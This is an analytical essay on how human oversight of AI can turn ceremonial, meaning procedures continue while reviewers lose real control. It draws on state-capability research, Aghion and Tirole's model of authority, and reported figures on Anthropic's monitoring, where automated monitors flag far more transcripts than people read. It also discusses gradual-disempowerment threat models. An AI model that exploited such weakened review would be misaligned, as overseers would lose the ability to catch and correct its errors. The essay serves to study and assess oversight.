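# Detecting human oversight that keeps its procedures after AI has taken over the decisions

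## What state-building research says about institutions that look right and do not work

Many decisions need a person's approval before they take effect, such as when a pharmacist checks a prescription or an official grants a building permit. These approvals are meant to stop bad decisions, but people can keep giving them after they have stopped making a difference. Construction permits in Sudan are an example. According to the World Bank's Doing Business indicators, a Sudanese firm that followed the law exactly when building a warehouse in 2014 would have waited about 270 days for its permit. The Bank also surveyed 108 firms there that had received a permit. Of these, 101 had waited less than 15 days, and the median wait was five. Pritchett (2019) compares the two figures in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* and argues that, in a weak state, such a quick permit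 most likely reflects a deal between the firm and an official to bypass the review. This is an inference, because the survey did not record what the officials checked, but it is hard to see how they could have completed a nine-month procedure in under a week.

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) can decay in the same way. A hospital committee or a lender's review board can go on meeting, voting and approving after an AI system has taken over its decisions. Someone, perhaps a regulator or a new board member, then has to judge whether the oversight is genuine or ceremonial. Genuine oversight can change outcomes and does so when there is reason to. Ceremonial oversight follows its procedure but would not change the outcome when the AI is wrong or when people would have chosen otherwise. Minutes, signatures and a written policy look much the same in both cases. Better evidence comes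 from establishing what powers the reviewers have, reading their records closely, planting known errors, varying the AI's advice, and testing whether people could still do the work unaided. These checks all depend on the distinction between an institution that looks right and one that works, which international development researchers worked out for ministries, courts and schools.

### Form and function

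An institution's form is what it looks like, and its function is what it does. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) describe confusing form with function as one of the most common and damaging mistakes in sixty years of development policy. They asked how governments and aid agencies could spend billions of dollars on reform, decade after decade, and end up with so little ability to run a school or a court. Their answer relies on a few terms they introduced in an earlier paper, *Capability Traps*.

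Isomorphic mimicry means adopting the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides a lack of function. "Isomorphic" means having the same shape, and the phrase comes from biology. *Building State Capability* (2017), a later book by the same three authors, gives the example of the scarlet kingsnake, which has the coloured bands of the venomous coral snake but no venom. A ministry can do something similar, without anyone intending to deceive, by copying the laws, job titles and organisation chart of a ministry in Denmark.

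Mimicry helps produce a capability trap, in which an organisation keeps looking active while its ability to do its job stays flat or declines. Reforms follow one another, consultants hold training sessions, and after ten years the organisation can do no more than it could at the start. Premature load bearing, which means giving an organisation tasks beyond its present ability, makes matters worse by damaging the ability it has.

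### Schools, budgets and a courthouse

In 1996 a team led by the economist Jean Drèze surveyed government schools in selected Indian states and found 48 percent of teachers absent in the rural areas it covered. The Indian government responded in 2001 with a nationwide programme that paid for buildings, new teachers, teacher training and better teaching methods. Enrolment rose, and many people considered the programme a major success. When the survey team returned in 2008, it found more children in school and many better buildings, but teacher absence was again 48 percent. Pritchett and colleagues describe the second figure as very preliminary, so the exact match deserves little weight. But a separate nationwide exercise that tested children district by district also found no systematic gain in basic reading and arithmetic.

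Mozambique rebuilt its public finances after its civil war, with new laws and a modern information system that the money now flows through. Donors grade such systems with a common framework, Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability, and Mozambique scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B on the indicators for what the law and official procedures provide for, and a C on those for what officials do in practice. The budget documents were exemplary, but internal audit was poor, and reports from the offices that deliver services were weak or missing. Officials in the line ministries said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. The gap is only one letter grade, and a C may still be respectable. The case is useful mainly because the same framework graded both form and function.

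The gap was most visible in the Solomon Islands, where a foreign assistance mission tried to restore security and justice after the violence of the early 2000s. It left behind a state-of-the-art jail and courthouse, each costing millions of dollars. In the first year, the courts used the new courthouse twice, and the jail held a handful of inmates. A backlog of 800 cases kept growing because magistrates seldom visited and officials were paid only when there was money. *Building State Capability* adds that a police station two blocks away had hundreds of cases waiting, most of which did not need a courthouse.

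The researchers chose these cases because they knew them well, so the cases are useful for seeing how the gap arises but are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

### Why looks can be enough

To explain why such gaps last, Pritchett and colleagues describe an ecosystem with several levels. Agents are leaders and front-line workers, such as teachers, police officers and tax collectors. They work in organisations, which are part of a system that supplies their money and their permission to act. The table gives the two extremes at each level, following the fuller version in the 2017 book.

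| Level | Where looks earn support | Where results earn support |
|---|---|---|
| System | Closed to new organisations and ideas; judges a proposal by its fit with an agreed agenda | Open to them; judges a proposal by whether the work gets done better |
| Organisation | Imitates respected institutions | Demonstrates success |
| Leaders | Keep the organisation going | Create value for the public |
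| Front-line workers | Serve themselves, or merely comply | Work towards the organisation's purpose |

Every organisation needs legitimacy to get a budget and staff. It can earn legitimacy by showing results or by resembling something that people already trust. Getting results is slow and expensive, and the attempt may fail in public, while resemblance is quick. A restaurant that only resembles a good one soon loses its diners. But a police force or a court has no competitors, gets its money through politics, and often has no agreed measure of whether it does its job. Under those conditions, an organisation that works hard for results takes more risk than one that passes the right laws and files the right reports, and gains little more, so mimicry is a sensible strategy and perhaps the best available.

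The incentive then affects the staff. If the organisation has no measure of results, its managers cannot reward anyone for producing them, so they check compliance instead. *Building State Capability* describes a researcher who had shown that an unusual classroom technique raised children's reading scores and took it to the senior official in charge of education. The official explained that the job was to make sure the ministry followed its rules, not to find ways to improve learning.

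A new leader may not be able to change this. Researchers in the Indian state of Rajasthan set out to test several police reforms with the full support of the officer who had formal authority over the force. For some of the reforms, including new work schedules, the police who were told to change did so exactly as much as the comparison group, which had no such instruction. Leaders who want to innovate also cannot prove to skeptical superiors that the new way is better, because nobody has settled what "better" would mean.

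By the time an outsider notices the dysfunction, it may be too severe for ordinary management to fix. According to the book, 5 to 7 percent is an achievable rate of staff absence, and tighter administration can bring a rate of 10 or 12 percent back down. Studies of health workers in the Indian states of Rajasthan and Karnataka found absence rates between 40 and 70 percent. At that level, stricter leave rules, biometric attendance checks and threats to dock pay had no effect or made things worse.

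### What overload does

Mimicry alone would leave an organisation's capability unchanged, but premature load bearing can reduce it. In Kenya and Pakistan, for example, as the official duty on a type of goods rose, the share of the goods' value that customs officers collected rose too, though by less. At an official rate of around 60 percent the collected share stopped rising, so further increases only widened the gap between the official rate and the collected share. A higher duty gives importers more reason to bribe officials not to collect it, and past some point the officials accept.

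Construction permits show the same pattern across countries. The 2017 book compares the legal time for a permit with the time firms reported in 63 countries. Firms reported an average of 58 days where the legal time was under 200 days, and 47 where it was over 300. Later work that Pritchett summarises adds a score out of ten for each country's administrative ability. In countries that score two or less, an extra 100 days of legally required procedure is associated with a larger share of firms getting a permit in about two weeks, and stricter rules seem to reduce compliance in every country below four. These are correlations between countries, and they may partly reflect governments writing stricter rules because people were already ignoring the old ones.

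Pritchett's account of the mechanism is still persuasive. An unrealistic rule puts officials under constant pressure not to enforce it. They begin to make exceptions, and exceptions become the norm. After that, few people have a reason to repair the system. Firms find it easier to make a private deal than to lobby for a better law. The campaigners who won the strict law oppose relaxing it, and politicians enjoy deciding whom to excuse.

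*Building State Capability* compares organisations to armies, and distinguishes a force that is always incompetent from a "paper tiger". A paper tiger has trained soldiers and good equipment and performs well on parade, but it falls apart under modest pressure in battle, usually suddenly. An inspector who visits such an organisation on a quiet day will see real ability and misjudge how it behaves when the work is heavy or the stakes are high.

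### Centuries to Singapore

Pritchett and colleagues wanted to show that the trap is general, and they had few reliable measurements over time. They therefore worked out a country's past pace from its present position, much as one can work out a tree's average growth from its height and its age. They took an index of government effectiveness for 2008 and rescaled it so that Somalia, the lowest country, scored 1 and Singapore, the highest, scored 10. If a country scores *s* and has been independent for *t* years, its average progress has been at most (*s* − 1)/*t* points a year. The distance left to Singapore is 10 − *s*. Dividing the distance by the pace gives

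years needed = *t* × (10 − *s*) / (*s* − 1).

Myanmar gained 1.5 points in sixty years of independence, reaching a score of 2.5. At that pace of 0.025 points a year, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. Repeating the calculation with two other indices and averaging the results gave 672 years for the 15 weakest countries and 209 years for the next 15.

The estimate assumes that the scales are linear, so that a point near the bottom represents as much ability as a point near the top, and that each country started from nothing at independence. The paper notes that the second assumption favours the countries, because it overstates the progress of any that inherited some ability. The weakest assumption is that the past average rate will continue. South Korea and Singapore itself were once developing countries, and both reached a high level of ability within a few decades. The formula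 also multiplies the result by the years since independence, so a country with Myanmar's score but only thirty years of independence would need 150 years, half as long as Myanmar, although its government works no better. Results differ greatly between indices, and Haiti needs 583 years on one and 4,080 on another. The indices record people's judgements of how well a government performs, so an assessor impressed by good laws may score a government partly on its form rather than its function.

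A second calculation avoids some of these problems by using ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption from 1985 to 2009. The median country made no progress on either. Nearly all of the 30 lowest-rated countries had gone backwards, so at their own pace they would never reach the target. The 2017 book repeats the exercise for 102 developing countries with newer data and a lower target, roughly the level of Uruguay. It found 49 countries with weak or very weak ability in 2012, 36 of which had trended downward since 1996. Guatemala would never reach the target at its recent pace, but would reach it in 2584 at its long-run pace and in 2108 if it matched the fastest tenth of countries. The book stresses that none of this is a forecast. The individual numbers are too fragile to quote on their own, but the finding that many weak states have stood still or declined through decades of reform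 does not depend on them.

### Ceremony and decoupling

Sociologists had described the underlying behaviour a generation earlier, in rich countries and in organisations not considered failing. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations would have formal structures if those structures did not coordinate the work. Researchers had repeatedly found that people in organisations broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and evaluated work too vaguely to control it. These findings conflicted with the standard theory that organisations have formal structures because structure is the best way to coordinate complicated work.

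Meyer and Rowan answered that society holds strong beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a research unit or certain accounting methods. They call these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effect on the work, not that they are false. An organisation that adopts the expected parts gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the parts are useful. It also gains some protection, since using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

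The expected parts often get in the way of the work. An organisation would become less efficient if it enforced them strictly, and would lose support if it dropped them. So its members keep the expected parts but do not follow them closely in their work. This lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what its members do is called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so members instead rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs. When an organisation never checks its own results, the lack of checking may therefore help sustain the decoupling.

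Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations grow so alike. They argued that competition had once pushed firms and governments towards bureaucracy, but that imitation had since taken its place. In Beckert's (2010) summary, an organisational model spreads once it has become institutionalised, and structures converge on it. DiMaggio and Powell named several pressures that can spread a practice without evidence that it works. Coercive pressure comes from outsiders on whom an organisation depends, as when lenders require a poor country to pass a law on competitive bidding. Normative pressure comes from professions with settled ideas of good practice. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when people who do not know how to handle a new problem copy somebody who seems to be coping.

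### Whether copied forms can acquire their function later

Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, objected in *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013) that imitation had an unfairly bad name. In biology mimicry helps the mimic, and governments have often copied one another successfully. Japan in the Meiji era (1868–1912) modeled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's, and the copies worked very well. When Sweden reformed its budget in the 1990s, its officials closely studied an index that ranked the budget institutions of European countries. Chile borrowed international ideas for a budget process that already worked, and Mexico later borrowed from Chile. Krause argues that governments seldom know exactly why an institution succeeds elsewhere, so copying a good performer and adapting the copy is a reasonable way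 to begin.

Krause does not defend every copy. Adopting a form only because a donor pays for it is a problem for the donor, but it may be a rational choice for a government that would otherwise have to raise taxes. The harmful case is what Krause calls "institutional ventriloquism", in which foreign-funded advisers plan and carry out reforms for a state too fragmented to act as one body. A study of eight countries emerging from conflict found that seven had tried to introduce multi-year budget plans, and only one attempt could count as a success.

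*Building State Capability* argues that the process of arriving at an institution matters more than its final shape. Public bodies in today's rich countries had to prove that they worked to win control of their fields from opponents and from older, local ways of doing the same job. That struggle gave their members a shared purpose, which the book compares to an immune system. A transplanted organisation lacks this defence, so political patronage or some other common problem will sooner or later disable it. Similarly, top tennis players hit their forehands in nearly the same way, but nobody can acquire Roger Federer's forehand without years of practice. The book accepts that faking it until you make it may work for a while for one person at certain tasks, but denies that it builds lasting ability in an organisation whose work is complex and contested. Its remedy starts from a problem that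 local people want solved.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Krause also uses the tennis comparison, and agrees that a copy fails unless people adapt it to its surroundings. Krause also concedes that nobody quite knows why some copiers succeed and others don't. The Japanese case leaves that question open. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) asks why Meiji Japan managed to modernise its state when Qing China did not. The objection does establish that a gap between form and function on a single date proves little about the future. A young institution that is still learning can look identical to a hollow one that will never learn. Telling them apart requires measuring function again later. In the Indian schools, the two measurements were twelve years apart.

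Terence Wood raised a different doubt in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011). He noted that health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries even where the quality of government had not, and suggested that imitation might bring enough competence to be worth having. He may be right, but the 2017 book offers another explanation. New technology or rising incomes can improve people's lives even if the state becomes no more capable. Good outcomes therefore do not show that the institution in charge produced them, including when that institution is a review board whose AI system is usually right.

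### Measuring form and function separately

The practical lesson is to measure an institution's form and its function separately and compare the two. The form is what the law, the procedure or the organisation chart provides for. The function has to be measured from a different source, because an organisation that depends on looking right will produce documents that look right. In Sudan, the legal time came from experts' estimates of what the rules required, and the actual time came from firms that had applied.

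A high score for an institution's form is not a reliable guide to how well it works. Global Integrity, an organisation that monitors corruption, gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 points out of 100. Oxfam's *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* points out that Uganda ranked 126th in Transparency International's 2008 index of perceived corruption. That index is based on opinions, which can lag behind events or exaggerate them, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap between law and practice.

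A direct test of function is better where one is possible. *Building State Capability* describes one that Chong and colleagues published in 2014. Nearly every country has signed a convention that requires its post office to return undeliverable foreign letters within thirty days, so the formal rule is the same almost everywhere. The researchers sent ten letters with false addresses to each of 159 countries. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within ninety days. Twenty-five countries returned none in that time, and sixteen of those never returned any. The researchers counted the letters themselves, so the result did not depend on post offices' reports about their own work.

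## How AI could take over the work while the procedures stay

When an oversight body such as a credit committee or an ethics board adopts AI, its members usually know the work and have done it for years. Their oversight becomes ceremonial only if they lose that ability. They can lose it without anyone deciding to hand over control, through a series of changes that each save time and look sensible when people make them. This whole sequence is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

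### From summary to signature

A bank might require a loan officer to approve every business loan before paying it out. At first the officer reads the application, accounts and references, and forms a view. The bank then brings in an AI system to gather these documents and summarise them. The officer can still open the originals, but relies on the summary to know what is in them. If the summary leaves out a lawsuit against the applicant, nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

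Later the system also drafts options, such as a smaller loan or one with extra security, and the officer picks one. After that, the system recommends one of the options. The officer can accept the recommendation with a click but has to write an explanation to disagree, so the recommendation becomes the default.

Because the files now arrive prepared, the bank sends more of them. An officer with seven hours a day can spend half an hour on each of 14 files, but only five minutes on each of 84. If it takes twenty minutes to read the accounts properly, the officer can do so for only a few files. Some years later, the officers who could judge a business from its accounts are out of practice or have retired, and their successors have only worked from summaries. When a regulator questions a loan, the bank truthfully replies that a qualified officer reviewed and approved it.

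Groups can follow the same path, as the table shows with invented examples.

| Stage | Loan officer's sign-off | Research ethics board | City council |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gathers the evidence | Summary of the accounts | Summary of the study plan and its risks | Summary of residents' comments |
| AI drafts options | Possible loan terms | Possible conditions for approval | Alternative versions of a bylaw |
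| AI recommends | Approve or refuse | A decision letter ready for the chair | One version, with arguments for it |
| Volume grows | More files a day | More studies per meeting | Longer agendas and longer bylaws |
| Skills fade | Officers cannot read accounts unaided | Members miss flaws in a study's design | Councillors cannot explain the details |
| The body defends its standing | Every file has a signature | Every study had a quorum and a vote | There was a hearing and a majority |

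The council differs from the other two because its job is to settle what residents want, a question that often has no correct answer. An ethics board, by contrast, fails when it overlooks a danger to the people in a study. The council's oversight can become ceremonial even if the AI makes no factual mistakes, once the debate no longer affects which version passes.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the end of this path "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is still formally part of the process but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They argue that people and AI systems adapt to each other under pressure from the organisation, until reviewers only confirm the AI's output. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this condition is. The path does not require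 an AI system that seeks power, because people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a theory of this kind of shift. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

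A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but has good reason not to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Someone who overrules a proposal without understanding it will probably pick something worse. An ill-informed superior therefore often does best to rubber-stamp proposals, and real authority passes to whoever has the information.

The mathematics shows how far this can go. In the version of the model that best fits AI review, the reviewers receive a recommendation and then decide how hard to check it. Let *B* be the value of the right decision, and suppose that a wrong one is worth nothing. Let *α* be the chance that the AI recommends what the reviewers would choose if they knew all the facts. Let *E* be the chance that they find out those facts for themselves, at a cost of *g*(*E*). Their expected gain is

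*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *α* × *B* − *g*(*E*).

Extra checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than (1 − *α*) × *B*, the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by what is at stake. The benefit of checking therefore falls as the AI improves.

Suppose that the AI is right in 75 percent of cases and the reviewers find it worthwhile to establish the facts in half of all cases. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 250 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers stop 125. A new version is then right in 95 percent of cases, so the benefit of extra checking falls to a fifth of what it was. If each further check takes effort in proportion to the number already done, the reviewers will cut *E* to a fifth as well, from 50 to 10 percent. The AI now makes 50 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers stop five.

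Outcomes have improved, since 45 bad decisions in a thousand get through instead of 125. But the reviewers now change only five decisions in a thousand, down from 125, and their catch rate has fallen from 50 to 10 percent. Their right to reject any recommendation is unchanged. On these numbers, they have not been careless, because the burden of more checking would outweigh its benefit. This is the best argument for letting reviewers give up some real authority, and it holds as long as the AI remains as good as they believe.

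An AI system that prepares the evidence also affects how much effort it takes to check that evidence. If the originals are hard to find or too long to read, reviewers will settle for learning less. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A summary with links to the exact passages is closer to hard information than a confident paragraph without them. Reviewers who cannot study every case can use their formal authority to demand hard information. If some options would do real damage, they can refuse to approve anything until they have evidence that rules those options out.

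Overload and urgency also shift real authority downwards. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each, and a deadline makes a cursory check more likely. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the documents arrive, when they usually have to accept them. Adding reviewers may not help, because each member of a board gets only part of the benefit of careful reading and may leave it to the others. Under some assumptions about the effort involved, though, several readers together find more than one would.

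The theory also implies that a body shouldn't be judged by how seldom it intervenes. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from cases where a superior deliberately leaves minor matters alone and overrules only on important ones. They suggest looking at whom people try to win over, since those who want something will go to whoever can give it to them. If applicants to an ethics board began writing their proposals to suit its software rather than its members, that would be a sign that the software had taken over the decisions.

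One of Aghion and Tirole's conclusions does not carry over to AI. They find that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss cannot interfere much and people search harder for good projects when they expect not to be overruled. An AI system does not need that encouragement, so a board that oversees one does not gain this benefit by being too busy to look.

### The loop that weakens review

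In the model, the superior knows how often the subordinate's proposals are the right ones. A real board has to estimate this, and it learns mainly by checking. When its members check less, they also learn less about whether they can afford to. The result is a loop:

more reliance on the AI → less practice → weaker review → fewer errors found → more trust in the AI → more reliance on the AI

In the example above, the reviewers caught five of 50 wrong recommendations. Suppose their skills fade until they catch only 2 percent of the errors, while the AI stays the same. They now find one error in 1,000 cases instead of five. A board that knows only its own records will conclude that the AI has become five times as reliable, and will see a reason to check even less. Even if the AI's errors double to 100, the reviewers will find only two, and the records will still look better than before.

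Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between people's reliance on a system and the reliance that independent evidence justifies. Repeated good experiences increase reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to reduce it.

The board is then in a capability trap. The loop may even start before the AI performs well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. A hospital that expects AI to read its scans in five years may train fewer specialists now, and then need the AI because it has too few.

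Several things can interrupt the loop. Reviewers may spend the time they save on the hardest cases and get better at them. An organisation can also test whether less practice leads to weaker review by asking its people to do the work without the AI. Errors may also become known from outside evidence. For example, a bank will find out within a few years if borrowers are not repaying, even if its officers missed the problem. The loop is more dangerous for an ethics board, which may never hear about a risk it overlooked.

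### When rules demand more review than people can give

If a person must approve every AI decision, the reviewers' workload grows with the AI's output, which can double in a month, faster than reviewers can keep up. This risks premature load bearing. Officials in weak states coped with unrealistic rules by making exceptions, and reviewers with too many cases can cope by approving them in batches or from the summary. A reviewer who could have examined 20 cases properly in a day may instead click through 500 and get no practice at examining any. The Sudanese permits and the customs duties make this plausible for AI review but do not prove it.

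In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published estimates of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so the estimate depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

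Anthropic's monitoring shows how little of this activity people could examine. Its AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked roughly 20,000 of them, or about 0.002 percent. A second monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers receive the 50 or so with the highest priority.

If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, reading all 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours a week, or more than 400 people working full time. Reading 50 takes a little over eight hours. Anthropic has avoided premature load bearing by not asking people to read them all. But the reviewers see only one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the ranking now largely determines what counts as a serious incident. Whether this is good oversight depends on how many serious cases are among the other 99,950, which can't be determined from the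 published numbers.

Human oversight also appears to be less common on harder tasks. The Decoder reports another Anthropic study, which looked at how customers use its models through their own software. Some form of human oversight was involved in 87 percent of the AI's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. "Some form" is a broad category, so even the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that people were paying close attention.

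### Where the comparison with weak states breaks down

Many weak states never had a working court or tax office, whereas most boards that now adopt AI had members who could do the job. This makes the boards' decline easier to detect, because an investigator can compare present decisions with old case files, and some of the people who decided those cases still work there. Recovery may also be faster, at least while those people remain.

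The contrast is only partial. Most weak states have also become weaker since the 1990s, so the state-building cases involve decline too. And some oversight bodies are new. A committee that a company sets up to supervise an AI system may have worked from AI summaries since its first meeting, which would make it more like the transplanted courthouse than the experienced loan officer.

The advice to judge institutions by their results also works less well for human oversight of AI. When teachers are absent, children do not learn to read, and parents can see it. But when a loan officer stops checking, the loans may be better than before because the AI is good, so oversight can be ceremonial for years while results are excellent. An investigator therefore needs to know what the reviewers would do when the AI is wrong.

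The incentives to keep up appearances look similar. Donors rewarded governments for passing the right laws, and regulators or customers may reward a company for having a review board and a written policy. Courts may accept a signature as evidence of due care, or they may ask what the signatory knew. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real authority, so that directors face more liability when they are involved in fewer activities. That would make courts look beyond formal approval, but directors with too much to oversee would be liable for less, which would give them a reason to stay overloaded.

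Unlike a police force, a bank also has competitors, and it loses money if it makes bad loans. But competition makes slow review expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how soon a company loses money from its bad decisions.

The estimates of how long weak states will take to progress do not apply here at all. They ran to centuries because building a capable bureaucracy is slow, whereas the shift at Anthropic took six months, and a board can change how it works almost as quickly as it can buy software. The idea of the paper tiger applies well, since a board whose AI handles the routine cases may look competent until an unusual one arrives. The prediction that overload damages ability also applies well, although the effect of overload on AI reviewers needs to be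 measured directly.

### From single boards to whole societies

Some researchers expect the same process to affect entire governments and economies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because people can steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies the work and the revenue, that need disappears and voting loses much of its force. Politicians might still pass the laws while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Oversight boards might remain in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and any serious review of those systems might itself need AI.

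The paper draws a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. The comparison is a good reason to ask whom an institution depends on. But the argument assumes that AI will outcompete people in almost every role, and the paper forecasts the consequences without measuring them. It acknowledges that measurement is hard, partly because there is often no external standard for how well a society serves its members. Even if the forecast for society is wrong, a single board can become ceremonial, because that requires only one good AI system and more cases than the board can review.

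The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go further and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities and a free press. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another. Isolation adds to the loop because board members who each consult an AI system in private have less reason to argue with each other, so the board may get worse even if every member remains skilled. But their general claim is too strong. They leave little room for a board whose AI finds evidence that the members would have missed, and they predict destruction, whereas a ceremonial board can survive for a long time.

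A third argument, from the preprint *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), is that more regulation of AI can leave organisations with more committees and less control. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, for example, its technology, compliance, legal and data teams each get part of the responsibility, and nobody clearly has the power to stop the system. Some of the new committees can only advise. An outside supplier owns the software and can change it without the bank fully seeing how. When something goes wrong, several layers of approval delay the response. This argument goes further than decoupling because the growth of the rules itself weakens control, much as overload does in weak states.

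The preprint does not oppose regulation, and it presents its propositions as ideas for others to test. A good test would follow the same organisations before and after a new rule and measure how quickly they can stop a faulty system. Simply comparing companies would not be enough, because those with the most complicated AI are likely to attract the most rules and also to have the most trouble controlling it, even if the rules do no harm.

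The evidence so far is about delegation and does not show that people have lost control of what they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. But these were individuals who had chosen their own tasks, and a board that receives a finished recommendation is in a weaker position.

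AI may also move from execution into planning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult points in real research where someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

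## Defining real control and checking the reviewers' powers

Before reading a body's minutes, an assessor should write down what the body exists to prevent or decide, and what would change without it. For a bank's credit committee, the assessor might write that it exists to stop loans to businesses that cannot repay, and that without it the bank would pay out every loan its AI system recommends. An assessor who starts with the minutes can easily find a purpose that fits whatever the body does. If the committee mostly catches missing signatures, the assessor may conclude that this is what it exists to do.

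Published work often gives little help with this step. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on AI language models and found that writers call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

### Oversight as a difference in outcomes

The second half of the note compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Oversight is genuine only if it changes outcomes when there is good reason to, not arbitrarily. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 loans, of which 50 are bad. One committee refuses 40 of them, including 35 of the bad ones. Another refuses 100 at random, which stops about five bad loans and 95 good ones. The second committee changes more than twice as many outcomes but is much worse at telling bad loans from good ones, so an override rate alone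 can't show whether oversight is genuine.

A city council's decisions can be compared with what its members would have chosen themselves. If most councillors would have preferred a different version of a bylaw after hearing the arguments, but the AI's version passes because it was first on the agenda, the council has lost control. It is harder to establish what councillors would have preferred than to establish that a loan was bad. One way to find out is to ask them what they want before they see the AI's recommendation.

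The comparison also depends on what would happen without the committee. If the bank's fraud department would have stopped the same 35 loans, the committee adds little, even though its record looks excellent. A strict committee can also have an effect without refusing anything, because branch managers stop sending it weak applications. The assessor should therefore ask what people would submit if the committee did not exist. An AI system will not submit fewer weak applications to a strict committee unless somebody uses the committee's refusals to correct it.

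If the AI has made no serious mistakes, past decisions may not show how a committee would respond to one. The committee's powers are easier to establish. If reviewers cannot stop a loan, or would seriously harm their own interests by doing so, there is little point in measuring how attentively they read.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs independent information, meaning facts that do not come through the AI. A loan officer, for example, could check the original accounts or telephone the applicant. A second summary from the same AI system would not count. The reviewer also needs enough competence to judge the facts, which a later test of unaided work can establish, and enough time to review the number of cases that actually arrive.

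The reviewer also needs the authority to stop or change the outcome, and must be able to use it without penalty. Even an hour of extra paperwork or a reputation for slowing everyone down is a penalty.

Meeting one condition well rarely makes up for missing another. A reviewer with clear evidence needs less time, but nothing can replace authority. For example, an expert with unlimited time can do nothing about a loan the bank has already paid out.

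A lack of authority may also affect the other conditions. In an experiment that ended with a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared overseers who had a meaningful choice with overseers who had none. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding doesn't show that they actually knew less, but reviewers who know that their decision makes no difference might well stop trying to understand the case. An easy first question for an assessor to ask reviewers is whether they would feel responsible if an approved case went wrong. An answer such as "not really, it would have gone through anyway" describes a lack of authority.

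### Where the published frameworks differ

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reached a similar list by asking when a person can reliably avert a risk. The person must have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know that the risk is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to decide on that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

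The amount of causal power a reviewer needs depends on the task. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may need only the freedom to disregard the software's ranking of applicants. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. Self-control can also fail because the job is badly designed, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

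On this account, a reviewer who could not have known about an error, or could not have stopped it, is not morally responsible for it, even if they signed off on the decision. This is a problem for organisations that want a signature mainly so that somebody is answerable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

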